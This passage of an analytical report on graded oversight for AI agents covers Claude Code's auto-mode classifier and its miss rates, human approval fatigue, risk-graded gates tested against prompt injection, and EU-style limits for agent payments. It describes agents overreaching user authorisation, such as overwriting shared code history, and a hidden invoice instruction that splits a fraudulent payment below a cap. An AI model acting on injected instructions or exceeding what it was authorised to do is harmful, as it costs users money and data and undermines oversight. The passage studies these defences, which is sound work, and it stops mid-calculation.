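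Raza and colleagues publish an 80% cut-off for confirmation, but an agent that skipped confirmation for one payment in six would still pass. A bank is better placed to set a stricter limit because it knows its own volumes and losses. It can use the published failure rates to decide what to test first, which for GPT-6 Astra would be payments and anything that sends data outside the company.

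## Whether stricter checks on risky actions work: experiments and field data

An operator that knows which actions its agent is most likely to get wrong can check those more strictly and leave the rest alone. The fullest record of a company trying this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these questions with an automated gate called auto mode. The company has published the gate's design and error rates, an experiment comparing it with people, and data from real use.

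### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has specifically allowed | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | None, because version control lets the user review the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere | A classifier |

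Many users had given the agent broad permissions to save time, such as permission to run any Python script. Auto mode suspends these permissions because they would let scripts run without being checked by the classifier. The second tier also has a gap, since an edit inside the project can do damage.

The classifier is a language model with more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, relying on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping reviews on shared systems. If a rule applies, the classifier checks whether the user authorised that particular action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as authorising a fix.

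The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This makes the check more independent of the agent. But if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, a payment gate built this way couldn't determine whether an account number came from the invoice.

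Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, even if the user asks for them. It covers sending code or secrets to an outside service, and companies can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

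### Two stages, two decision thresholds

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage goes over the same information again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out |
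|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action but can't block one that the first stage let through. Adding it therefore has the same effect as loosening the decision threshold: fewer false alarms and more misses. The 52 overreaching actions come from real sessions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 17% is uncertain. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

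In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Giving the classifier more detail about the files and destinations involved has helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic added the detail.

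Whether the looser setting is the right one depends on how common dangerous actions are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. In that case, it is worth having only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic does not report how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use, so outsiders can't check its choice this way.

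The second invented bank can do the calculation. Its agent proposes 20,000 transfers a month, of which 100 are wrong. A wrong transfer costs $500, and a question to staff costs $1. If a payment gate had the error rates in the table, the first stage alone would stop about 1,690 sound transfers and miss about 7 wrong ones. Both stages together would stop about 80 sound transfers and miss 17 wrong ones. Using the first stage alone, which is the stricter setting, costs roughly $1,600 more in questions but prevents about $5,200 of harm, so the bank should use it for transfers. It could use the same classifier with the looser setting for other actions. The calculation assumes that staff recognise a wrong transfer when the gate shows them one.

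### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

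People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Person approved | Person stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

Adding human review after the classifier would have helped very little. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, people stopped only 6. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

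People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

There are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The dangerous command was unrelated to the task, which may have made it easier for the classifier to spot than a real overreach. The classifier missed 11% of these commands, compared with 17% of the real overreaching actions. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the study can't compare people and the classifier at the same false-alarm rate.

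Still, people would have had to stop more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better than the testers did, but they would have to do far better for routine approval to be a dependable safeguard.

### What happened in real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts a task. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve most commands, which are harmless. People may also reject plans more often because plans give them more to disagree with, such as a choice of design. The decline from 17% to 5% in the experiment is better evidence of approval fatigue, because refusing was always the right answer there.

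The permission checks asked about everything, but many users had found ways to avoid most of the questions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It examined only sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scored 7. Harm scoring 7 or higher without an explicit request from the user appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

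These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. If the monitoring had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making the known harm slightly more common in auto mode.

Users also choose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more dangerous work, and auto mode looks safer than it is. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without a break, which may give it more chances to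 do harm in each session.

Vorwerck reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Gusto's team saw as a sign that it was useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and a session contains 26 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

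### Where people should still be asked

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. A project's settings file can't turn auto mode on or switch off permission checks, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't also bring in the stranger's choice of safeguards. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans the following week. Its published evidence covers only Claude Code, where version control can reverse many mistakes, while an app that sends email has no equivalent way to undo them.

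Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some customers also restrict particular kinds of action. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, one engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally checks the code reviews that Claude writes for other people. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These accounts come from Vorwerck's interviews with satisfied customers for Anthropic's own website. They illustrate what experienced users want to control, but they don't show how many errors the extra checks catch.

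The experiment supports asking people about fewer actions, since every unnecessary question uses up attention they may need to catch a dangerous one. But asking less often will not be enough, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If a bank sends only its large transfers to staff, it should keep the automated check on them too. It should also plant errors to see how many its staff catch, because people who know they are reviewing a large payment may be far more careful than a tester working through routine prompts.

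### Systems that grade the check by risk

Several research groups have built checks that treat risky steps differently from safe ones. Most of their tests use attacks, in which someone plants instructions to make the agent do something the user doesn't want. We can therefore learn more from the results about which designs work than about how often an agent will make mistakes without being attacked.

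The simplest design hides a dangerous tool until the agent has permission to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls this risk-aware causal gating. An agent summarising an email can't send one because the send tool isn't among its options. The tool appears only when the task requires it and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The paper compares this design with a filter that also showed only the tools needed for the next step but ignored risk. Across seven models, the share of attacks that led to a high-risk action fell from 25% to zero, and the agents still completed every task that needed a high-risk tool.

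The uniform 25% comes from the test's design, in which a dangerous tool offered a shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. The risk-blind filter exposed that tool each time. The improvement is real, but its size depends on how many such tasks the test contains. The protection also fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation, and it doesn't prevent a payment of the wrong amount once the agent has access to the payment tool. A bank could use it to keep the transfer tool out of most conversations, but would still need a check on the transfers themselves.

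*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) describes another design, which assigns points to each step and limits the total for the task. The system grades each step by its tool, whether it can be reversed, and whether it sends anything outside. Without further adjustments, a low-risk lookup uses 0.4 of the task's 20 points, and a high-risk irreversible action uses 13.2. The system simulates 200 possible outcomes for each proposed step and focuses on roughly the worst 5%. If their weighted score exceeds the points remaining, it rejects the step and tries another.

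The same action can therefore pass early in a task and fail later. After 18 lookups, only 12.8 points remain, and the irreversible action needs more than that. This is useful if the earlier steps exposed the agent to an attacker's text, but in a long, harmless task it just blocks the last step.

Pan and colleagues compared their system with eleven other defences on three benchmarks. On one, attacks placed in the user's own message succeeded 77% of the time with no defence, 64% with the best alternative, and 45% with their system. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the system as they did without it. When the researchers replaced the worst-case estimate with an average, attacks succeeded about 79% of the time across the same four models, no better than with no defence, and the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. This supports limiting rare severe outcomes directly, as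 the bank would do by capping the size of a transfer.

A 45% success rate for attackers is still far too high for a bank. The system also needs 2.3 times as much computation as an unprotected agent. Pan and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 37% on another benchmark, but this is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent did not complete. By the same measure, an unprotected agent, which has no gate to raise an alarm, has a false-alarm rate of 43%.

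### When checking everything strictly is safer

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an agent handling tasks such as loans and insurance claims. Simple rules give each step a risk score, based partly on how much power the tool has. If the last five scores add up to more than 1, a stronger and more expensive model checks the step. Otherwise, a cheaper one does. Five steps that score 0.22 each add up to 1.1, so a series of mildly suspicious steps can trigger the stronger check even though no single step looks dangerous.

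They tested the system on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests, running each case once:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved | Uses of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 41 | 44 | 0 |
| Stronger model for riskier steps | 16 | 42 | 138 |
| Stronger model for every step | 9 | 40 | 646 |

Grading the checks saved a lot of computation, but checking every step with the stronger model stopped seven more attacks and approved only two fewer legitimate requests. If a successful attack can cost thousands of dollars, paying for about 500 more checks is clearly worthwhile. People should be asked about only a few actions because their attention runs out, but a model does not have that limit. An operator that can afford it should consider running a strong automated check on every step that could lead to a transfer and using the graded approach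 only for human review.

Checks can still be too strict. Two other defences in the same test let through only one and three attacks, but they approved 9 of the 107 legitimate requests. The timing of the check also matters. When a strong model without the rest of the system checked each action after it had run, attacks succeeded as often as with safety instructions alone. Moving that model's check before the action lowered the rate from 38% to 18%.

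### What the agent does after a check

A gate's drawbacks depend partly on what happens after it blocks an action. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. They used it in two ways with an agent built on GPT-4o. In the first, a warning ended the task. In the second, the agent received the warning with an explanation and could try something else.

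With no guard, attacks succeeded 56% of the time and the agent completed 27% of its ordinary tasks. A guard that ended the task and one that explained the problem both cut the attack success rate to about 1%, but the agent completed 21% of ordinary tasks with the first and 43% with the second. In another test, with a smaller agent, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only the grade and 7% when it received the full explanation. Better feedback makes false alarms less harmful, so an operator can set a stricter decision threshold.

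The simplest approach is to tell the agent to stop when it is unsure. In tests by Bonagiri and colleagues, the safety gain from this depended heavily on the wording and the model. Telling agents only that they could quit produced less than half the safety gain of listing the situations in which they must. With the detailed instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, GPT-5 quit 12%, and Llama 3.1 8B quit none. A written instruction to be careful therefore doesn't set a definite threshold, and an operator that switches models may get a very different level of caution from the same instructions.

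### Separate thresholds and a single one at the same cost

The most useful experiment for deciding between separate thresholds and a uniform one would test the same gate with a single threshold for all actions and then with a different threshold for each action type. Researchers would set the thresholds so that both versions stopped the same number of harmless actions, then compare how much harm got through. A brief search of the literature found no such experiment.

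Rahman and colleagues come closest, although their thresholds apply to fields within a tool call, not to types of action. They replayed recorded attacks on six models and compared several defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| Single calibrated threshold | 6.0% | 16.4% | 35.0% |
| Separate calibrated thresholds | 0.0% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
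| Fixed trust labels | 2.1% | 30.4% | 27.5% |
| Fixed cut-off applied field by field | 2.1% | 6.6% | 32.3% |

Separate thresholds stopped every attack but interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields, so part of their advantage over the single threshold may come from being stricter overall. To find out, the researchers would have to tighten the single threshold until it interfered with the same share of harmless fields. The trust labels interfered with nearly that share and let a few attacks through, but they are a different kind of defence, so comparing them with separate thresholds doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from strictness either. The simple fixed cut-off let through no more attacks than the labels and interfered with far fewer harmless fields.

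The case for separate thresholds is stronger when conditions change. Rahman and colleagues set thresholds using one group of attacks and models, then tested them on eight other combinations, with a limit of 2% on harmful changes to fields such as the payee. Separate calibrated thresholds stayed within the limit every time, while a single calibrated threshold did so about 58% of the time. Separate thresholds set without statistical calibration also stayed within the limit every time, so the separation seems to have mattered more than the calibration. These tests did not hold false alarms equal either. They also used recordings of agents' steps, so they could not show how an agent would respond to a block.

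A single threshold can also have the same effect as separate ones, depending on what the score measures. *POLAR* (2026) accepts any plan that scores at least 0.80, whatever tools the plan uses. The score depends on how completely someone could undo the plan's least reversible step, so a plan that deletes data has a harder time reaching 0.80 than one whose changes can be exactly reversed. A bank could do the same by scoring each action by its expected loss instead of its chance of error, and asking a person whenever that loss exceeds the cost of asking.

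A small increase in the cut-off can still reject many more plans. The 979 plans that *POLAR* accepted in its tests had only four different scores. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would reject 11% of them, and raising it to 0.90 would reject 32%. *POLAR* does not measure how much harm either change would prevent.

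## Payments: error limits that already depend on the amount

European payment law already sets lower fraud limits for larger payments. A bank or other payment provider must normally verify a customer before sending an online payment. It may skip this check on a payment that looks low-risk only if its fraud rate is below the limit for payments of that size. These limits apply to fraud rather than mistakes, so an operator of AI agents can copy the structure of the rules more easily than their figures.

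### Ceilings that fall as the amount rises

The check is known as strong customer authentication. The customer has to provide at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check also has to be tied to a particular amount and payee. The annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) gives the highest fraud rates at which a provider may skip it:

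| Size of payment | Remote card payments | Remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Under *Article 18 Transaction risk analysis*, a provider must have a low fraud rate and also give each payment a risk score in real time to use the exemption. If it finds a warning sign such as malware, unusual spending or a payee in a high-risk location, it must authenticate the customer. The exemption combines a limit on the fraud rate, a cap on the amount and a decision threshold for each payment.

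The provider calculates one fraud rate for all its remote card payments and another for all its remote credit transfers, whatever their size, then compares each with the three ceilings. If its card fraud rate is 0.05%, it can skip the check on a €200 card payment but not on a €400 one, which requires a lower rate. Someone submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), concerned that few providers would then qualify for the exemption on larger payments. The EBA replied that the regulation's wording requires the overall rate.

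A provider's overall fraud rate can still be under the ceiling when the rate on its larger payments is far above it. Suppose card payments between €250 and €500 make up 5% of a provider's total by value, and 0.1% of the money in those payments goes to fraudsters, which is ten times the ceiling. If the fraud rate on everything else is 0.005%, the overall rate is just under 0.01%, and the provider may keep skipping the check on those larger payments.

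The fraud-rate ceilings roughly match a constant expected loss per payment. If fraud took the same share of payments of every size, a provider at the card ceilings would lose on average about 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. For credit transfers, the figures are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 cents. The €500 card ceiling is about three times as strict as it would be if it followed the other two. The regulation's introduction says only that the maximum amount should correspond to a very low fraud rate, and doesn't derive the ceilings from an expected loss.

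The rules also depend on the type of action. The introduction to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* treats three actions as low-risk: viewing a balance, repeating a payment to a payee the customer has already confirmed, and moving money between one's own accounts at the same bank. Providers may therefore skip the check on these too.

### How providers measure fraud, and what happens if there is too much

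*Article 19 Calculation of fraud rates* defines the rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90-day period. To skip the check on payments of up to €250, a provider with €10 million of card payments in that period can have at most €6,000 of fraud, whether that is 60 frauds of €100 or one of €6,000.

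Fraud counts in full even if the provider recovers the money. The harm-budget formula allows a looser limit when someone can reverse a failure, but a European provider can't make up for weak prevention with quick recoveries. Auditors must check the figures. If a provider discovers a fraud late, the EBA says the provider must count it in the quarter when the payment took place and check whether that quarter's rate was too high.

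A provider whose rate exceeds a ceiling has to tell its regulator how it plans to bring the rate back down. Under the chapter *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, a provider that stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters must immediately stop using the exemption for payments in that range. Customers can still make those payments but have to authenticate them.

An operator could adjust an agent's autonomy to its measured error rate in the same way. The second invented bank might let its agent send transfers of up to $100 without approval while its error rate is below 0.1%, and up to $500 while the rate is below 0.02%. If the rate rose to 0.05%, staff would go back to approving transfers above $100. The bank could also make the agent's autonomy expire on a fixed date, as Zeltser's scheme for security teams does.

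Under the regulation, the EBA is expected to review the ceilings using providers' fraud figures. A brief search found no study that isolates the ceilings' effect on fraud, so the scheme is better evidence that regulators can write and audit graded limits than that the ceilings are set at the right levels. The European Commission proposed new payment rules in 2023, but the search found no evidence that newer EU rules have changed the ceilings.

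### Why the ceilings don't transfer directly to agents

An agent can make a costly mistake that isn't fraud. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The customer authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so a fraud rate would probably not include these bookings. It would also miss rent paid to the landlord on the wrong day. An operator that copies the European scheme should count every payment that differs from what the customer asked for.

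The measure is also stable only over a large volume of payments. The second bank's agent makes 60,000 transfers a quarter. If the average transfer is $500, the total is $30 million, and the strictest European ceiling would allow $1,500 of fraud. One fraudulent transfer of $2,000 would exceed that. A large provider with billions in payments can tell a bad quarter from a worsening trend much more easily.

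Waiting for two bad quarters is also slow for software that can change overnight. If an update raised the bank's error rate on transfers from 0.1% to 1%, six months at the new rate would cost $600,000. The bank would need to check its results within days of an update, and a cap on losses would protect it in the meantime.

Some of the existing checks also work badly when the customer is using an agent. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that many fraud systems raise an alarm when an account makes several payments in quick succession, which an agent may do for good reasons. An agent also can't provide a fingerprint when a check requires one. One proposed solution is for the customer to authenticate once and give the agent a token, a digital pass that works only for a limited time and purpose. The European rules are a partial precedent, since they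 let a customer who doesn't yet know the final price authenticate a maximum amount.

### How agents can pay today

The strictest safeguard is to ask the customer to approve every purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and Wagman reports that its agents can pay merchants only after a person approves each purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that always needs approval does little more than speed up checkout. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is another reason not to rely on approval.

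Other arrangements let the agent act alone within limits. Freshfields describes card tokens on which the customer sets spending controls, and wallets that hold a fixed budget the agent can spend without further approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer asked for and approved. A provider can also compare each payment with the customer's original instructions before sending it.

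| Control | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every payment | Payments the customer notices are wrong | The customer approves without reading |
| Approval above a set amount | Large payments the customer would reject | Many small wrong payments |
| Cap per payment | The loss from one payment | Many small wrong payments |
| Pre-funded wallet | The total loss until someone adds money | The agent wastes the whole balance |
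| Signed mandate | Payments outside the recorded instructions | The agent misreads a preference but stays within the mandate |

Wagman argues that most permissions cover prices, timing and product details but not the customer's priorities. A better mandate might tell the agent never to buy anything nonrefundable without asking. Under that rule, the agent would have had to ask before booking the flights on the wrong weekend, which a $5,000 cap allowed. This approach resembles sorting actions by reversibility as well as by amount.

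### A cap, a failure limit and many small payments

An operator usually needs both a cap, which limits how much money one error can lose, and a failure limit, which limits how often errors happen. For example, a small business might let an agent pay 500 supplier invoices a month, with a cap of £1,000 per payment and a failure limit of one in 500.

With only the cap, no wrong payment can cost more than £1,000, but all 500 could be wrong, for a loss of £500,000. With only the failure limit, the agent makes one wrong payment a month on average, but that payment could be for £50,000. With both, the expected loss is at most

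500 × 0.2% × £1,000 = £1,000 a month

An attacker can get around the cap by splitting a payment. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay £9,600 in twelve instalments of £800, each below the cap. Twelve failures are far more than the business accepts in a month, but it may find this out only after the money has gone. A limit of £2,000 a day to any one payee would stop the third instalment. The fraudster could then spread the payments over six days or several accounts, so the business would also need a monthly limit and a person to approve new bank details. A wallet holding £5,000 would limit the loss to six instalments, unless it refills automatically.

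Splitting a payment also distorts a failure rate that counts payments. Without a cap, the same deception would produce one failure if the agent sent £9,600 at once and twelve if it sent the money in twelve instalments. The European fraud rate avoids this problem by counting value, which is £9,600 either way. But small errors barely change a rate based on value, and a bank may want to know about 100 wrong payments of £5 because the same fault could later affect a large payment. The bank could track both rates.

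Lawmakers anticipated the problem of many small payments. Under *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, providers may skip authentication on online payments of up to €30 without meeting a fraud-rate ceiling, but only if the customer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The second option is looser, since five payments of €30 come to €150. The British version, in the FCA Handbook's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, replaces the €30 and €100 limits with £25 and £85. The Commission's 2023 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)367* (2023), similarly limits purchases charged to a phone bill to €50 each and €300 a month.

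### What British regulators ask for

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) at first relied on its existing rules. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported that the FCA would regulate AI agents through the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act in customers' interests. On its general AI page, the FCA says it plans no extra regulations for AI and prefers flexibility to detailed rules.

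The regulator has since become more open to changing the rules for payments. In March 2026, it said it would consider whether payments by agents needed new or different regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). By October, it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

On November 24, 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that build or use financial agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. A firm that deals with a customer's agent should work out what the agent is allowed to do and what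 the customer has consented to, and consider whether to accept payments from agents at all.

Albu, Stan (2026), *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) all describe the guidance, but none of these accounts includes a maximum error rate, a spending cap or a ranking of actions by risk. The regulator appears to leave those choices to firms. Firms could meet the expectation about autonomy and controls by setting separate limits for separate actions, or in other ways.

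Stan explains that, under the guidance, a company may need the regulator's authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. A budgeting assistant could therefore need authorisation after an update that lets it pay bills, even if its answers about spending stay the same. Business Quarter reports that the regulator's separate advice for consumers describes both approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits.

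*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on November 30 the FCA described good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". If regulators accept that, they will need another way to decide which payments an agent can make alone, and the European fraud ceilings are an obvious model.

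### Who bears the loss

British law gives people two main ways to recover money from a bad payment, and an agent's payment may qualify for neither. In the commentary *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, RUSI, a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster's account.

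The first way covers unauthorised payments, which banks must refund promptly. But a customer can consent to payments in advance, and the business allowed its agent to pay invoices, so its bank could argue that the business authorised this one. The second covers scams in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, payment providers have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for many such scams. But the rules define a scam as deceiving a consumer, and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

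Liability is even harder to assign when the agent makes a plain mistake, such as misreading a date or booking the wrong hotel. There is no fraudster, so the scam rules don't apply, and the customer may have authorised the purchase. No rule currently determines who bears the loss. Wagman lists five parties who might: the customer who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider.

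Responsibility is clearer when a bank runs its own agent. Albu reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. This doesn't settle who must refund every mistaken payment. Freshfields suggests that banks agree in their contracts with developers on how to share losses. It also says some firms may have to restrict agents' access altogether if they can't protect customers from disproportionate risk.

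Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, suggests that regulators split authorisation into two stages. In the first, the customer might give an agent a budget of £100 a month. The second would determine whether each payment stayed within the customer's instructions, and the company that deployed the agent might be partly responsible if one didn't. The split would help with a £150 payment, but it would help less with £80 spent on the wrong thing unless the instructions said clearly what the money was for. Wagman would assign losses in advance to whoever could prevent them most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

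Who bears a loss also affects the failure limit a bank would choose. Under the British scam rules, the sending and receiving providers each pay half of a reimbursement, up to a total of £85,000. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud through agents in a similar way. If the second bank paid only half of each $500 loss and put $250 into its harm-budget formula, its limit on wrong transfers would double from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though each mistake would do the same harm. If customers bore the whole loss, the formula would give no limit. The bank should therefore use the full loss, whoever pays it.

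## Crisis responses and ordinary chat: two limits in the same conversation

When a customer tells a bank's agent that they want to die, the agent's reply needs its own failure limit, because a bad reply can contribute to a death, which nobody can reverse. The bank can't cap that harm the way it caps a payment. The reply needs a separate limit even though the agent needs no tool to send it and it looks much like an answer about overdraft fees in the bank's logs. Not replying can also do harm, since a suicidal customer who gets no answer for an hour may give up on finding help.

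### Four failures, four limits

An agent can fail someone in crisis in several ways, and a change that makes one failure rarer can make another more common.

| Failure | Example at the bank | Why it needs its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | A customer writes that their family will manage better without them, and the agent answers only the question about the joint account | The customer gets no help at all |
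| Harmful content | The agent agrees that the customer is a burden | It can do damage even when the agent has recognised the crisis |
| Poor referral | The agent gives a helpline number that doesn't work in the customer's country | The customer may not try again |
| Needless alarm | A customer jokes that a bill is killing them and gets a helpline number | Each one does little harm, but almost any customer can trigger one |

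*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tests a scoring guide that separates failures in a similar way. The guide rates the potential for harm as low for a needless alarm and high for a missed sign of suicide risk. It also scores whether the chatbot asks directly about safety and whether it guides the person to human help. Clinicians used the guide to rate 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians all worked for the company that developed the guide, so outsiders might agree less.

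Models that avoid one kind of failure often commit another. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on conversations written by clinicians. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% for pointing the user to help and 46.0% for calming the situation.

An operator who chooses a model by its overall score can therefore pick the wrong one. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, one setup of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.99 out of 100 overall and 86.49 on handling risk. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly lower overall (96.79) but higher on handling risk (92.89).

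### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in danger, because so few users are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it flags 1,350 correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about 12% of its flags are correct.

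A detector that judges single messages would raise a larger share of false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same error rates, only about 4% of flagged messages would contain such signs.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and they rely on imperfect detection. If OpenAI's method caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, and the estimate wasn't corrected for these errors, the true figure would be about 0.06% instead of 0.15%. The true figure could also be higher, since people who only hint at a plan don't count as explicit cases. Bentley and colleagues give OpenAI's total as roughly 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million users. At that scale, the invented detector would wrongly flag about 8 million people every week.

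Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the agent does after a flag. If it only asks how the customer is and shows a helpline number, seven needless messages for each useful one seem acceptable. If it called the police after every flag, about seven in eight calls would concern people who had shown no such signs.

An operator can use the loose detector for the mild response and add a stricter check before contacting anyone else. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones:

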